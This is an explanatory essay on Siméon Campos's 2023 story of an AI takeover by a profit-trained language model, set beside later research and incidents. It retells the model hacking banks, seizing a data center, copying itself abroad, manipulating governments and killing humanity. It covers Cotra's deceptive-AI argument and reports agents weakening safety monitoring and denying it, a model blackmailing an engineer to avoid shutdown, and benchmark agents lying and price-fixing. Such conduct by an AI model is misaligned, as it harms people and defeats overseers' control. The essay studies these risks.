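# Siméon Campos's "AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs" (2023)

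## The post and what it drew on

*AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* is a short story that Siméon Campos posted on 16 April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about advanced AI publish their ideas. An LLM, or large language model, is a neural network that learns to predict text, and its developer can train it further to write code and take actions. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control of the world's future, and humans can no longer overrule them. Over the story's five phases, an American company trains a very large language model to maximize profit, and the model starts hacking, copies itself abroad and eventually kills everyone.

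Campos wanted to start from a few technical assumptions and see what he could learn from one specific story. He wrote that the exercise had been very useful because it made him notice how much an AI could gain from rivalry between states and how much depends on whether it can copy itself onto other people's machines. He chose to share the text without a lot more work, rather than leave it as a Google Doc, because several people had found it useful.

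Most of the text was four months old when the post was published, which dates the draft to mid-December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT and three months before GPT-4. The contents fit this date, since Campos compares his model's training to ChatGPT's and every AI system he names comes from 2022 or earlier.

The reception was friendly but small. The story has 42 points and 15 comments in a list of posts under Campos's LessWrong username, simeon_c, and a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum drew 29 points and one comment. In the same LessWrong list, a request for AI companies' views on pausing AI progress, posted five days earlier, has 141 points.

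Campos worked for a year on a language-model startup in 2021, according to the Foresight Institute, which later made him a fellow. He also co-founded EffiSciences, which has trained hundreds of French students in AI safety. He then founded SaferAI, which works on how AI companies should manage risk. According to the OECD's *Siméon Campos* page, he is a technical expert at the international and European standards bodies, and SaferAI rates the leading AI companies' risk management. In October 2023 he criticised the companies' voluntary safety policies in a long post, "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the European rules for the most capable models, Campos (2025) described SaferAI as an adviser to governments and companies. The takeover story is an early and untypical piece of his work, most of which has since been about standards,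 ratings and the measurement of risk.

### The training methods of 2022

The first phase of the story is mostly a list of training methods, and Campos took nearly all of them from systems that existed when he wrote.

The model in the story is built on pretraining, in which a developer has a network repeatedly guess the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that make it up, to make the right token slightly more likely. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Campos's reference point was PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022 and kept private until March 2023. It had 540 billion weights, and Google trained it on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, news, computer code and social media conversations, using 6,144 of its own chips. The story's model is pretrained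 for two months, at a scale nobody had tried, on human-written and synthetic text.

A network that predicts web pages well does not necessarily do what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the text-prediction objective "misaligned". They addressed this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes actions followed by higher reward more likely, and in RLHF the reward comes from human judgements. The OpenAI team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate and then ranked different answers to the same prompt. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then wrote answers, the reward model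 scored them, and an RL algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to produce higher-scoring answers. Human judges preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. However, the training target is a network's prediction of what a few dozen contractors and researchers prefer, which Ouyang and colleagues distinguished from human values in general.

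Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of them with an AI's judgements, a method called RLAIF. They wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", and had a model use it to criticize and rewrite its own harmful answers. They trained the model on the rewrites, then showed a model pairs of answers and asked which one fitted a given principle better. They trained the reward model on these choices for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness. The paper dates from 15 December 2022, almost exactly four months before Campos's post, so he either included RLAIF in his Phase 1 within days of the paper's release or added it later. It was a good choice, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLAIF as a major trend and cites early studies in which it did about as well as human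 feedback or better, at much lower cost.

Campos drew on Adept's *ACT-1* (2022), which the startup announced that September, for the model's ability to act as well as write. A user typed a request, and ACT-1 carried it out in a Chrome browser by clicking, typing and scrolling. In one demonstration, a single sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customer records. Campos discussed ACT-1 in October 2022 on The Inside View podcast, in the episode *Simeon Campos on Short Timelines, AI Governance and AI Alignment Field Building*. In his story, the model learns to use web pages by RL on the live internet, "a la ACT". That detail seems to be his own, since Adept wrote of large-scale human feedback and did not mention RL.

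The last ingredient came from board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, with no knowledge of the games beyond their rules. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, a way of looking ahead through possible moves. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, puts the arrangement in one line. For a position $s$, a network with weights $\theta$ computes

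$$(v, \pi) = f(s; \theta)$$

where $v$ is the expected result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and $\pi$ gives each possible move a probability. The search builds a tree of continuations from the current position. It spends most of its effort on moves with a high $\pi$, which keeps the tree narrow, and it uses $v$ to judge a position without playing the game to the end, which keeps the tree shallow. The program then plays the move that the search favours, and training pulls the network's first guess towards the result of the search. Over millions of games the network absorbs much of what it once had to work out by looking ahead. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero played 100 games against the chess program Stockfish and won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second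 to Stockfish's 70 million.

In the story, the company applies RL and tree search of this type to programming, and the model learns to write large code bases as well as the top one percent of programmers. Campos called this part speculative in a footnote. His intuition was that tree search might teach a language model to reach a conclusion in one pass that would otherwise take many passes.

Later work supports only half of this. RL did prove a powerful way to improve reasoning, and it is the main method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on the Chinese model of that name. But the same paper lists AlphaZero-style tree search among its "unsuccessful attempts". Text can continue in vastly more ways than a chess game, and the search is only as good as the network that judges each step. The DeepSeek team added that their failure did not rule the approach out, and *DeepSearch* (2025) proposes tree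 search to overcome a bottleneck in this type of training. Whether tree search works matters little for the story, which needs a model that programs extremely well, however it was trained.

In 2022 these methods belonged to separate systems. Campos assumed that one company would combine them in one model and scale it, and that assumption has held up well. GPT-5.4, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in March 2026, can operate a computer as a built-in feature.

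### Magma and Alex

Campos took the name of the company in the story, Magma, from Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which also uses a fictional company to explain its argument. Cotra worked at the time for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk.

Magma trains a single model, Alex, by what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Alex learns to predict text and video, then to imitate people at a computer. RL then rewards it on tasks from mathematics puzzles to business advice, largely according to how good the results look to human judges. Cotra assumes that Magma races to build the most powerful model it can, that this training is enough to produce a model capable of scientific research, and that the company makes only a "naive safety effort", in which it penalizes the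 bad behaviour it catches and then checks that the behaviour has gone. Alex comes to understand that it is a model in training, and what its judges like. Since the judges are sometimes wrong, honesty sometimes lowers its reward. Cotra's example is the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, and Alex finding out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Alex therefore gets the highest reward by always looking well behaved and deceiving the judges when that raises its reward. This does limited harm as long as Magma can easily shut Alex down. But Magma goes on to put a huge number of copies to work on research, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and at some point it becomes feasible for them to seize the machinery that delivers the reward. Alex could then give itself the maximum reward forever, which human overseers would never do. Cotra thinks that even if Alex wants something other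 than reward, it would still be better off without humans in charge. Penalizing failed attempts to take control would mostly select for models that wait for a better opportunity.

Cotra called the exact scenario very unlikely and did not offer it as a forecast. She deliberately assumed racing and a naive safety effort to find out what would happen without better precautions. People disputed her step from "deception earns more reward" to "training produces a deceiver". Some argued that honesty or obedience might be a simpler strategy for training to find, even if it earned slightly less reward. But Cotra thought a training process strong enough to produce Alex would be unlikely to miss a higher-reward strategy in just the way that would suit humans.

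Campos never mentions Cotra or Alex, so the debt is an inference from the name "Magma", which may have reached him second-hand. Karnofsky (2022), a colleague of Cotra's, had borrowed it by the end of August in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, and it was becoming a stock name for the leading AI company in such thought experiments. But Campos's Magma, like Cotra's, also makes a naive safety effort. It has the model attack its own defences to find weaknesses (red-teaming), is pleased with the failures this uncovers, and then lets the model loose on the internet with hardly any monitoring.

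Campos changed the reward, making profit the whole objective of the later training. Cotra mentions profit as one of the crude signals that people might fall back on once they can no longer follow Alex's work. The change makes the plot easier to believe but narrows the lesson. Cotra had chosen human feedback because many researchers already agreed that fully automated rewards were dangerous, while most of them were optimistic about human judgement, so a reader can accept every step of Campos's story and keep that optimism.

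He also changed the timing. Alex passes every safety test and acts when it expects to win, whereas Campos's model breaks out during training and leaves a trail, and its developers are investigating an anomaly within a day. By Cotra's reasoning, Campos's model ought to wait too, because it understands its own situation. The plot still makes sense because the model doesn't start with a plan for a takeover. It comes across theft while trying out ways to make money, the reward strengthens the habit, and each step up in scale pays better than the last.

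A month after the draft, on 13 January 2023, Campos asked LessWrong's readers, again as simeon_c, whether a language model that simulates an AI taking over the world might actually do so. Language models continue text plausibly, and he had noticed that a model playing an AI with extreme opinions very quickly concludes that humans should be eradicated. If RL then taught such a model to act in the world, it might attempt a takeover because someone had asked it to play that part. The one person who replied thought this possible in principle but rather unlikely for a model trained only on text, since most takeover stories are not meant as workable plans and such a model is a poor judge of its own reliability. Campos left the idea out of the April story, in which the model is driven by reward rather than by a role it is playing. It learns from its training text that some hackers have made fortunes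 and that money is a large part of power.

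## The scenario, phase by phase

### Phases 1 and 2: a model trained for profit

In Phase 1, Magma learns about the model's weaknesses through red-teaming, but the model also learns from it what defences surround it. Campos writes that by the end of the phase, the model is superhuman at hacking, excellent at manipulating people and at writing prompts for language models, and aware of the setup it runs in.

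Campos gives a reason for each of these abilities, but some of the reasons are thin. A model that has practised breaking its own restrictions would plausibly know what they are. His argument for manipulation takes half a sentence. He says a large language model is a human-level expert at most tasks that involve text, and he includes manipulation among them. Superhuman hacking is the largest claim. The model programs as well as the top one percent of programmers, but Campos doesn't explain how practice against its own defences makes it better than the best human hackers. He also introduces the story as a takeover by "human-level AI". The label is reasonable if it means a rough average over many skills, but the plot depends mostly on hacking, the one skill at which the model is superhuman.

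In Phase 2, Magma uses RL to train the model to maximize a company's profit in one-hour episodes, which are stretches of activity for which the model receives a reward. The model first practises in a simplified simulation, where it makes transactions and chooses a business model. Once it does well there, Magma founds a real company, AI Test LLC, and trains the model to run it on the live internet, with a terminal for typing commands to a computer and very little monitoring. The model does not excel at first, partly because it has no body and some people want to meet a business partner before they trust one. But its strategy improves as it faces competition and obstacles, and it gets better at pursuing instrumental goals, which are goals it pursues because they help it achieve others.

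This phase relies on sim-to-real transfer, which means applying a skill learned in simulation to the real world. Campos simply asserts that the model's abilities transfer "pretty well", and he gives no reason for the lack of monitoring. Commenters criticised both points. The demand for such a model is easier to believe. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. Carlsmith expects people to want AIs that pursue goals such as making a company as profitable as possible within a year, and to try to train them.

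### Phase 3: from one bank to a data center

For a few weeks the model tries to make money in ways that depend on people, who are slow. While exploring other options, it turns to hacking, which needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. It breaks into the website of a small Nigerian bank without human help and earns far more than before. Training strengthens the parts of the network that produced this behaviour. The model then does the same to several small banks in poorer countries and earns even more, and training strengthens the behaviour again.

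Campos doesn't name the RL algorithm, but the one in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how such a habit could form. The model makes a group of $G$ attempts at the same task, which earn the rewards $r_1$ to $r_G$. Each attempt then gets a score, its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The numerator compares the attempt with the group's average, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

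A toy example with invented numbers shows how a habit of theft can grow into a habit of bigger theft, as it does in the story. In two episodes the model does honest business and earns 100 and 120. In a third it robs a bank and earns 10,000. The average is 3,407, and the advantages are about −0.71, −0.70 and +1.41. Training therefore strengthens only the robbery, and it discourages the better honest episode almost as much as the worse one. Later, the model robs a bank in all three episodes and earns 10,000, 10,000 and 50,000. The average is now 23,333, so training strengthens only the largest robbery and discourages the other two, which fall below the average.

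Magma's situation would be messier than this example. DeepSeek's model could answer the same question many times, but nobody can replay an hour of AI Test's history, so Magma would have to compare each hour's profit with an estimate of what the model usually earns.

At this stage, the model doesn't need to want power, or even reward. Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot is probably processing information about trash at the time, so it gets better at noticing and collecting trash, without necessarily coming to care about the button. By the same logic, rewarding a bank theft strengthens whatever computations led the model to steal.

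But reward can only strengthen what the model has tried. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on what training selects for, points out that many current models probably finish RL without some kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them. Campos explains well why his model would try hacking. It has read about hackers who made billions, has a terminal, and has found that dealing with people slows it down.

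The model sets out to rob banks on a large scale, but Magma's monitoring limits how much traffic it can send, which it knows from attacking its own defences. It has also learned from coding that several copies can finish a job faster than one. It looks for somewhere to run another copy and finds 12 American data centers with enough high-end chips, none of which belong to Magma's supplier. After an hour of trying, it takes control of one in Montana. It deletes the work in progress there, starts a copy of itself and confirms that the copy can send more traffic than the original can. Campos doesn't explain how such a large model gets from one data center to another.

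By now the model is carrying out a plan with several steps, and Campos describes it as looking for a way to "achieve maximal reward". Turner's argument doesn't settle whether the model would seek this. Turner noted that starting from a pretrained language model, as Campos's scenario does, changes what reward acts on, but did not analyse how. Another problem is that the search for a way into the data center takes a whole one-hour episode and brings in no money. If each hour counts separately, the same formula that strengthened theft would discourage this search.

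Campos calls the original model the parent and its copies children. The parent tests prompts until it finds those that make the first child hack most efficiently, and the child then attacks American banks on a large scale. The child also gathers information from the computers it infects, and the parent can use this information to threaten people. The parent soon starts a second child, in China, that specializes in trading and market manipulation.

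### Phase 4: the company reacts

Twenty hours after "the first hack", Magma's developers are examining odd behavior from the night before. Their most advanced model has begun sending almost nothing but data files, mostly to a single address. The files turn out to be prompts that steer another copy of itself. It has also sent out confidential details of its security system, its goals and a forecast of what its operators would do once they found out.

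The developers tell their manager, who tells the board, and the board asks the parent's data center to cut the power. This takes a couple of hours. Nobody answers at the data center in Montana, and the board needs 8 more hours to persuade the US government to shut it down. Some of the country's best engineers then work for 10 hours before they realize there are more copies in China, Iran and Europe.

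| Time since "the first hack" | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 hours | Magma is examining the anomaly |
| About 22 hours | The data center cuts the parent's power |
| About 28 to 30 hours | Officials agree to shut down the Montana data center |
| About 38 to 40 hours | Engineers discover the copies abroad |
| 1 week | Epidemics begin in several places |
| 2 weeks | China is the leading power, and the AI designs robots |
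| No date | The AI kills the remaining humans |

It is not clear which hack the timeline starts from. If it is the Nigerian bank, the model goes from its first theft to an international operation in less than a day, enough time for at most 20 hour-long episodes in a row. If it is the break-in in Montana, the thefts could have taken weeks. Montana fits better, because the overnight anomaly is the traffic between the parent and its first child. Campos counts the epidemics and the robots from "the start of the accident", which is no more exact, though a day or two matters less for those events.

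Phase 4 assumes the copies can spread faster than people can decide what to do about them. Campos explains this better than anything else in the story, because each delay has an ordinary cause: a manager has to inform a board, a phone goes unanswered, or officials hesitate before an extreme step.

Meanwhile, the S&P, an index of large American companies' shares, falls 12%, rises 8% and falls another 7%, all within 12 hours. Together these changes leave the index about 11.6% below where it started (0.88 × 1.08 × 0.93 ≈ 0.884). A trader who caused the swings could have profited from each one, but Campos doesn't say how the second child moves the market or how much it earns. Social media fill up with memes and faked videos of investors recommending unusual stocks, and the news about the hack gets lost among them.

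### Phase 5: rival states, robots and extinction

The United States struggles to convince China, Iran and Europe to trust it and shut down the servers. The copies in China and Iran have made deals with the governments there to destabilize American society in return for a large share of the available computing power. Meanwhile, AI Test gains users faster than any website before it. It releases new features every day and beats existing AI companies in several markets, mainly virtual girlfriends. Bank of America notices that an account linked to AI Test is growing at record speed, but it profits from this and keeps quiet.

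After a week, epidemics break out in different parts of the world. The most advanced AI is now a system of many copies. It has improved its own code, so each copy needs much less computing power, and it plays Chinese factions against each other to get more computing power. After two weeks, China dominates, the United States is in chaos, and the AI has become intelligent enough to design robots that can replace humans at most tasks. It pays people to build them. Once it has enough robots, it starts killing the remaining humans so that nothing can limit the amount of money in AI Test's bank account.

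Campos explains why cooperation fails by giving each government something to gain from its deal, but he asserts most of the other events without explanation. He gives no cause or consequence for the epidemics, unless the phrase "remaining humans" hints that they have already killed many people. Cheaper copies mean more copies, but he doesn't explain how this leads to the system inventing robots that no human engineer could. He doesn't mention factories or materials either. The story covers everything from the design of the robots to the end of humanity in its last three sentences, and gives far more space to the anomaly at Magma.

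The scenario also has a simpler plot hole. Magma founded AI Test, so it knows which company the model is trying to enrich, and it has already reported the accident to the government. Someone could freeze the account or dissolve the company, but nobody tries to.

### A goal that outlasts the reward

Campos points out that the first child is "not in training anymore". The parent is still in training until the data center cuts its power, about two hours after the board hears of the problem. After that, none of the copies receives any reward, and the process that turned small thefts into large ones stops. Yet the copies keep enriching AI Test for weeks and finally kill everyone for its sake. This makes sense only if the model learned a goal that persists without reward.

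Carlsmith describes how that could happen. Suppose a developer rewards a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its training environment. The model might learn to want gold things in general. Nobody would notice during training, but in a place full of gold cupcakes, the model would go for the cupcakes and ignore the coins. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. In Campos's story, the company's profit and the number in its bank account rise together throughout training, so the model could have learned to care about the number itself. That would make the ending less absurd than it looks, because the number can keep rising in a world without people, even though money has no use there.

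The length of the episodes makes this harder to believe. Carlsmith thinks a model could train in ten-minute windows and still learn to maximize gold coins "over all time", because such a goal might earn just as much within each window. But the reward would not directly push the model to look beyond the window. Carlsmith illustrates this with an agent that can take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In 2020 experiments by Krueger and colleagues, simple agents trained with a basic form of RL learned to take the point. Some agents trained with another method, Q-learning, gave the points away almost 90% of the time, so the result depends on the details of training. Campos's model faces a similar choice when it spends an hour breaking into a data center for the sake of later profits.

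Campos describes Magma training the model to maximize profit over hour-long episodes, and he doesn't mention any judgement about the longer term. Magma could instead have deliberately trained a model to plan further ahead. Carlsmith notes that nobody has time to train a model on many year-long attempts at running a company, but a developer could reward short stretches of work according to whether they seem likely to lead to profit later. Carlsmith thinks this would make dangerous long-term goals more likely.

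We also can't tell from good performance in training what the model has learned. *The behavioral selection model* describes three possibilities: the model may want reward itself, want something in the distant future and seek reward as a means to it, or have a patchwork of habits and motives that happen to score well together. Events after Phase 3 would differ in each case. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a takeover only benefits a model that wants reward if the episode is long enough to carry it out, and an hour is far too short. With a patchwork, the copies might keep robbing banks and never move on to robots, although some patchworks would also favour a takeover. Campos's ending fits best with a model that wants the account to grow forever, and he never explains why training produced that model.

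It would help if each copy passed on an instruction to make money for AI Test, which would serve the same purpose as the learned goal. This would be a small change, since the parent already sends out a description of its goals along with its prompts.

### Could RLHF remove instrumental goals?

On 16 September 2023, five months after the story, Campos (posting as simeon_c) asked LessWrong's readers why AI companies couldn't, in the short term, just use RLHF to remove instrumental convergence. Instrumental convergence means that very different goals tend to call for the same intermediate goals, such as getting money and computing power and staying switched on. About a quarter of the 400 people in a poll Campos had run expected this to become a big problem for the companies within two years, and he wanted concrete examples of how. One reader expected trouble from RL on real-world tasks, where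 deceiving the human judges can be easier than doing the work. Another doubted that RLHF changes much below the surface, since users kept finding prompts that got around it.

The question applies to his own story, in which Magma uses RLHF before it trains the model for profit. Later evidence suggests that training can remove a particular bad behaviour fairly well, but that the improvement may not carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models, in fictional tests, sometimes did things like blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The safety training was mostly RLHF on chats, with no examples of tool use, and it did not carry over well to tests in which the model acted on its own.

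The Anthropic team then trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also contained reasoning about ethics and values, it fell to about 3%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits, so such training could hide a problem without solving it. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people on ethical dilemmas, worked as well on the tests and better on an older version of the audit. These gains persisted through later RL. Magma's RL would be a harder test because it rewards theft.

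RL does not always make instrumental goals more common. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown and self-copying to successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. Another AI judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning. The share that did rose from 25.0% to 38.2% after the model learned from preferences between answers, peaked at 46.1% early in RL, and fell to 11.8% by the end. The peak is uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point. The RL also rewarded correct answers to tasks such as mathematics and coding problems, where money and extra computers are little help, although they help a great deal in running AI Test.

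The prompt can matter more than the training. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 showed instrumental behaviour in 81.69% of cases when a short text at the end of the prompt encouraged it, and in 2.82% when the text discouraged it. In Campos's scenario, the parent writes the child's prompts and chooses them by how well the child hacks.

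## The objections of 2023 and the evidence since

The most detailed comment on *AI Takeover Scenario with Scaled LLMs* came from a reader who was "extremely skeptical" that LLMs could take over, and remained so after reading it. The reader still liked the story because it mostly avoids the "and then a miracle occurred" moment found in many takeover stories. The reader objected that a company is too complicated to simulate, that nobody would leave such a model unwatched, and that rewarding a model for attacking itself would be reckless. The reader called the simulation the central problem, and Campos answered that point first.

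### Simulating a company

In the story, the model practises in a simulated economy before it runs AI Test. The commenter compared this with robotics, where people struggle to simulate walking well enough for a robot with just six electric motors. A crude simulation of a company would teach the model nothing useful, and an accurate one would have to include the entire world. Running a company also takes far longer than a typical coding task.

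Campos replied that language models train on such varied material that they have to generalize to similar situations. He suspected that robotics is more sensitive to small details than planning is. He agreed that the long time horizon looked hard, but he thought LLMs were already good enough judges to provide a reward for almost any task.

People have since built many business simulators. Backlund and Petersson (2025) introduced a well-known one, *Vending-Bench*, from their company Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety. A language model starts with $500 and a vending machine that costs $2 a day. It has to find wholesalers, order by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. A formula largely determines what customers buy. For each product, another model, GPT-4o, makes up a normal price, normal sales and a price elasticity (how much sales fall when the price rises). The program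 then adjusts sales for the weekday, month, weather and choice of products, and adds random noise. GPT-4o also plays the wholesalers, using information from the web about the real companies. A language model therefore supplies much of the detail that would otherwise make a company hard to simulate.

In the first tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. But every model had runs that failed. In one, Sonnet acted as if its deliveries had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and announced that the business had closed. It tried to contact the FBI when the $2 charges continued.

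Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, about 31 times its starting money. According to *Vending-Bench 2*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, or about four times as much. Other simulators in *AutoVend* (2026) cover a supermarket, a cross-border online shop and up to four online stores that share a warehouse.

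But these are tests, and Campos's story needs a simulator that teaches a model skills that work in a real company. Results from real companies are much worse. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first, Claude lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a heavy loss. Newer models had better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. People still had to stock the shelves and rescue the AI from bad decisions. In one case, it was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Anthropic suspected that many of these mistakes came from training the models to be helpful, which made them do business like a friend who wants to be nice. Magma's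 model, trained for profit, might not have that weakness.

Other real shops have had mixed results. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) described a Stockholm café that was doing well two weeks after an AI took over. Four months later, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described a shop with no customers that was "losing money fast".

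The newest test gave the models the most freedom. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each invented and ran five real businesses, starting on 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reported that each business had $1,000, a bank account and no human help. All 15 lost money, $2,742 in total, and together they made 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, an average of $89 per business, partly because it spent so little on advertising, but it made no sales. Three days is very little time for a new company to find customers, and the rules banned contacting strangers to make sales. Still, the results give little support to Campos's assumption that skill in a simulated business carries over "pretty well" to a real one.

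Vending-Bench gives more support to another part of the story, in which a model pursuing profit starts to cheat. Andon Labs tells each model that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance", which is close to the goal in Campos's ending. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut the prices it had really paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower amounts. An earlier model, Opus 5, proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its games against other models. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it recognized at one point that price-fixing could be illegal but later moved towards it anyway. In one run it reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty.

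But Andon Labs never caught GPT-6 Astra, the model that earned the most, lying. Opus 5.5 considered colluding with its rivals about thirty times and refused each time. The benchmark also can't show whether a model would steal from banks, because it provides little beyond the tools for running a vending machine.

So the commenter was wrong that nobody would build a useful company simulator, but has so far been mostly right that success in one doesn't carry over to real business. Campos's plot can still work, because his model is unimpressive at honest business for weeks and only becomes rich once it starts hacking.

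### Leaving the model unwatched

The commenter also couldn't believe that Magma would move its model from simulation to the real world with so little monitoring. Even poor PhD students watch a robot "like a hawk" when they do this, the commenter argued. A company would have people watching, and probably other language models looking for misbehavior, if only out of self-interest.

Campos answered that some machine-learning engineers had told him that sometimes nobody looks at a training run for a day. He didn't think this would change much if the model were running in the real world. In his view, the commenter was assuming that developers take security more seriously than they do.

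A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba later reported a case that resembles Phase 3. During RL training, its language-model agent ROME used some of the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, although its tasks didn't call for this. The team found out through firewall alerts. ROME diverted computing power from its own developers, whereas Campos's model seizes somebody else's data center. The training also wasn't meant to reward mining, so the case doesn't show profit reinforcing theft, as it does in the story.

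OpenAI has disclosed many more incidents. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by the 16th of that month, most of them from May or June. In June, one agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about the breach until September, Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

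On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The Medicare breach did little direct damage, whereas a single break-in gives the model in Campos's scenario a base for an international operation. But people react faster in the scenario. Magma's board contacts the US government about a day after the first hack, while the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach about three months after it happened.

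The commenter was right that companies would monitor their models, and the firewall caught ROME. But the monitoring didn't prevent these incidents, and in two of them the agents weakened it. Campos's view that developers would leave gaps looks more accurate, even if Magma's almost complete lack of monitoring is an exaggeration.

### Training a model to attack itself

In Phase 1, Magma trains its model to find its own weaknesses. The commenter pointed out that a company can use a model for red-teaming without training it for that purpose, and called rewarding the model for success "pretty nuts" because it would mean deliberately training it to misbehave. Campos agreed that this wasn't very likely, but replied that "people would do that if it were useful."

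The difference between using a model to attack its own defenses and training it on the results matters for the plot, because the model keeps what it learns in its weights only if it is trained on the results. Campos's model looks for another data center because it remembers the limit on its traffic from its earlier red-teaming. If Magma had followed the commenter's advice, the model would have had to discover the limit again, which would probably have slowed it down rather than stopped it.

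The clearest recent evidence is about hacking in general. In April 2026, Anthropic cited a leap in hacking ability when it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations, which were to use it to secure their own software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. Epoch found less clear evidence that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. The same month, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

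This makes the hacking in Campos's story easier to believe and supports his point that companies will build a dangerous ability if it is also useful. It doesn't show that anyone rewarded a model for defeating its own safeguards. Anthropic also behaved more like the careful company the commenter had in mind than like Magma. The evidence doesn't clearly favor either Campos or the commenter on whether a company would train a model to attack itself.

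### Bad actors and benevolent takeovers

One commenter in the thread was more alarmed by people than by accidents. Users were already giving language models untested access to the web and to files, and someone had made ChaosGPT, a bot instructed to destroy humanity. The commenter feared that a bad actor would soon build an excellent red-teaming agent and use it for attacks. The many kinds of attacks people already try make systems more resilient, but the commenter doubted that this would protect anyone from a superhuman attacker.

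Six days after the story, Campos argued in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (simeon_c, 2023) that fear of bad actors can push a well-meaning company to race. If its leaders think a rival would abuse a very powerful AI, they will want to build one first. They may also want a strong defensive AI before weaker systems let many people make bioweapons or launch huge cyberattacks. Since users keep finding ways around a model's restrictions, the leaders may decide to release as little as possible and hurry to build the very powerful AI in private.

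For someone worried about accidents, racing is close to the worst strategy, because it leaves little time to understand a model and rewards the quickest fix for each problem. A company can limit misuse by restricting access to a model, but that doesn't stop the model from misbehaving on its own. Campos said accidents worried him more than misuse. He thought solving accidents would also solve misuse until very advanced AI arrived, when misuse would become a major worry again.

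One reader replied that the best way to stop the race is to convince people that it is suicidal. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, disagreed. He said a company that puts the chance of an AI takeover at 10% could still see a huge benefit in winning. He preferred to argue that the public shouldn't accept a 10% risk, and thought people could win that argument.

Another reader asked for stories about benevolent takeovers as well. Someone jokingly replied that most of the plot could stay the same, with an AI that needs power fast because it wants to help humanity, and then ends human suffering by lobotomizing everyone. The joke illustrates instrumental goals, since the middle of Campos's story hardly depends on what the AI wants. Someone else doubted that kinder stories would be useful, because harmful takeovers can reveal gaps in our controls and nobody needs protection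 from a well-meaning AI. But the lobotomy example suggests that people could need protection from an AI that means well.

### Baum's comparison

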